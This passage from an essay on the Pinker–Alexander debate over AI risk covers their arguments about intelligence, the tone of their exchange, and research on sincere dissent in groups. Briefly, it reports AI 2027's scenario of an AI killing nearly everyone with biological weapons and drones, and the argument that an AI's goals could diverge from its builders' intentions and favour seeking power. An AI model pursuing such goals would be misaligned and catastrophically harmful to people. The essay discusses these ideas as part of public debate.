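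Alexander also defended treating intelligence as one quantity. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also cited a 2017 joke paper that claimed to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human, because a snake is long but thin and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Although size is ambiguous in such cases, a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

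This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be ranked, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, because even a far cleverer scientist has to wait for a drug trial to finish. A rising benchmark score also doesn't show what goals an AI will have. People who fear AI usually argue that its goals could differ from those its builders intended, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Pinker could accept that GPT-9 will surpass humans in intelligence without accepting this separate argument about goals.

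Pinker and Alexander engaged with each other's reasons, and that part of the exchange was fairly productive. Pinker conceded that he had underestimated the models, and Alexander stated his case in a form that is simpler and easier to test than a story about paperclips.

### How the tone got in the way

Alexander called Pinker's letter "reasonable and charitable", but he also told him, "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable." He agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but said he had proposed one for a different reason. He joked that he would have preferred a duel, and he imagined reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watching him squirm.

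Much of this is comic exaggeration, but Alexander had some grounds for his complaint, because Pinker's remark about "membership" was aimed at people as well as at their arguments. The distinction between attacking an idea and attacking a person is sound, though it is easier to appreciate when the idea being called preposterous is someone else's. Even so, a charge of dishonour is much harder to settle than a disagreement about benchmarks, since Pinker would have to admit to bad faith to settle it.

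Pinker replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a 52-minute essay whose first heading is "Really? Really?" It begins by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker points out that when the forecast was published, its most likely year was 2027, which was about six weeks away when he replied. He also mentions that the authors' median dates were later.

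Alexander and Pinker might have written a joint list of measures instead of quarrelling. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026), writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, finds that they agree on a surprising amount, since both consider AI dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. This overstates the agreement, because many people would call Alexander's first choice, a global pause, a ban. But someone who wants independent oversight and someone who wants an international slowdown could both support compulsory audits.

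It is awkward to ask a man for his signature after accusing him of dishonour, and he would have to explain to his own readers why he was working with his accuser. The two sides in the joint essay disagreed just as openly about the future, but they started by describing both positions in terms that both accepted. Two exchanges can't prove that tone made the difference, since the people and the disagreements also differed. But tone probably helped, and it is one of the few things organisers can control.

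Public arguments may do more to persuade onlookers than participants. The writer Richard Hanania discussed AI by email with Pinker and interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, another critic of doom predictions. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania says these conversations shifted his views "quite a bit". He moved towards the sceptics, and people who fear extinction have to accept that inviting sceptics to talk could have this effect.

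### What a sincere critic is worth

A group that wants criticism could ask one of its own members to play the sceptic. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. They had small groups discuss a problem with one person who argued against the majority, either out of sincere disagreement or openly as a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of extra reasons for what they already believed.

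In a 2002 study of managers and other employees, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that groups whose members really disagreed looked for more balanced information before making a decision. Appointing a devil's advocate did less to balance the search.

This suggests that a campaign would benefit more from talking to Pinker than from having a colleague pretend to hold his views. But the experiments were short and the stakes were low. The dissenters also accepted that there was a problem to solve, and nobody tested dissenters who think the group is working on the wrong problem. Dissent that improves ideas in a laboratory may not lead to better laws.

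The time these talks take is a serious objection to them, particularly for people who expect catastrophe within a few years. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants in the institute's study spent about 1,200 hours between them, more than half a year's work for one person, and their estimates hardly changed. Campaigners facing a vote in Congress next month have better uses for that time. And a sceptic who repeats the same objection at every meeting isn't exposing any new weaknesses in the argument.

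The usual reply is that a group without critics can't tell which of its arguments are weak. That autumn's news coverage offers some support for this. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for hardly examining the extinction estimates from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and for either ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". If friendly interviewers never ask where a 10% estimate comes from, the people who cite it may first have to defend it to a hostile senator.

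How much time to spend on these talks therefore depends on what the organisers want from them. Changing a committed sceptic's mind takes a long time and, on the evidence of the 2023 study, is unlikely to work. Asking her which clauses of a draft bill she would oppose might take an afternoon. She could also mark the arguments she finds weakest, and the drafters could fix or drop them without first convincing her that the risk is serious.
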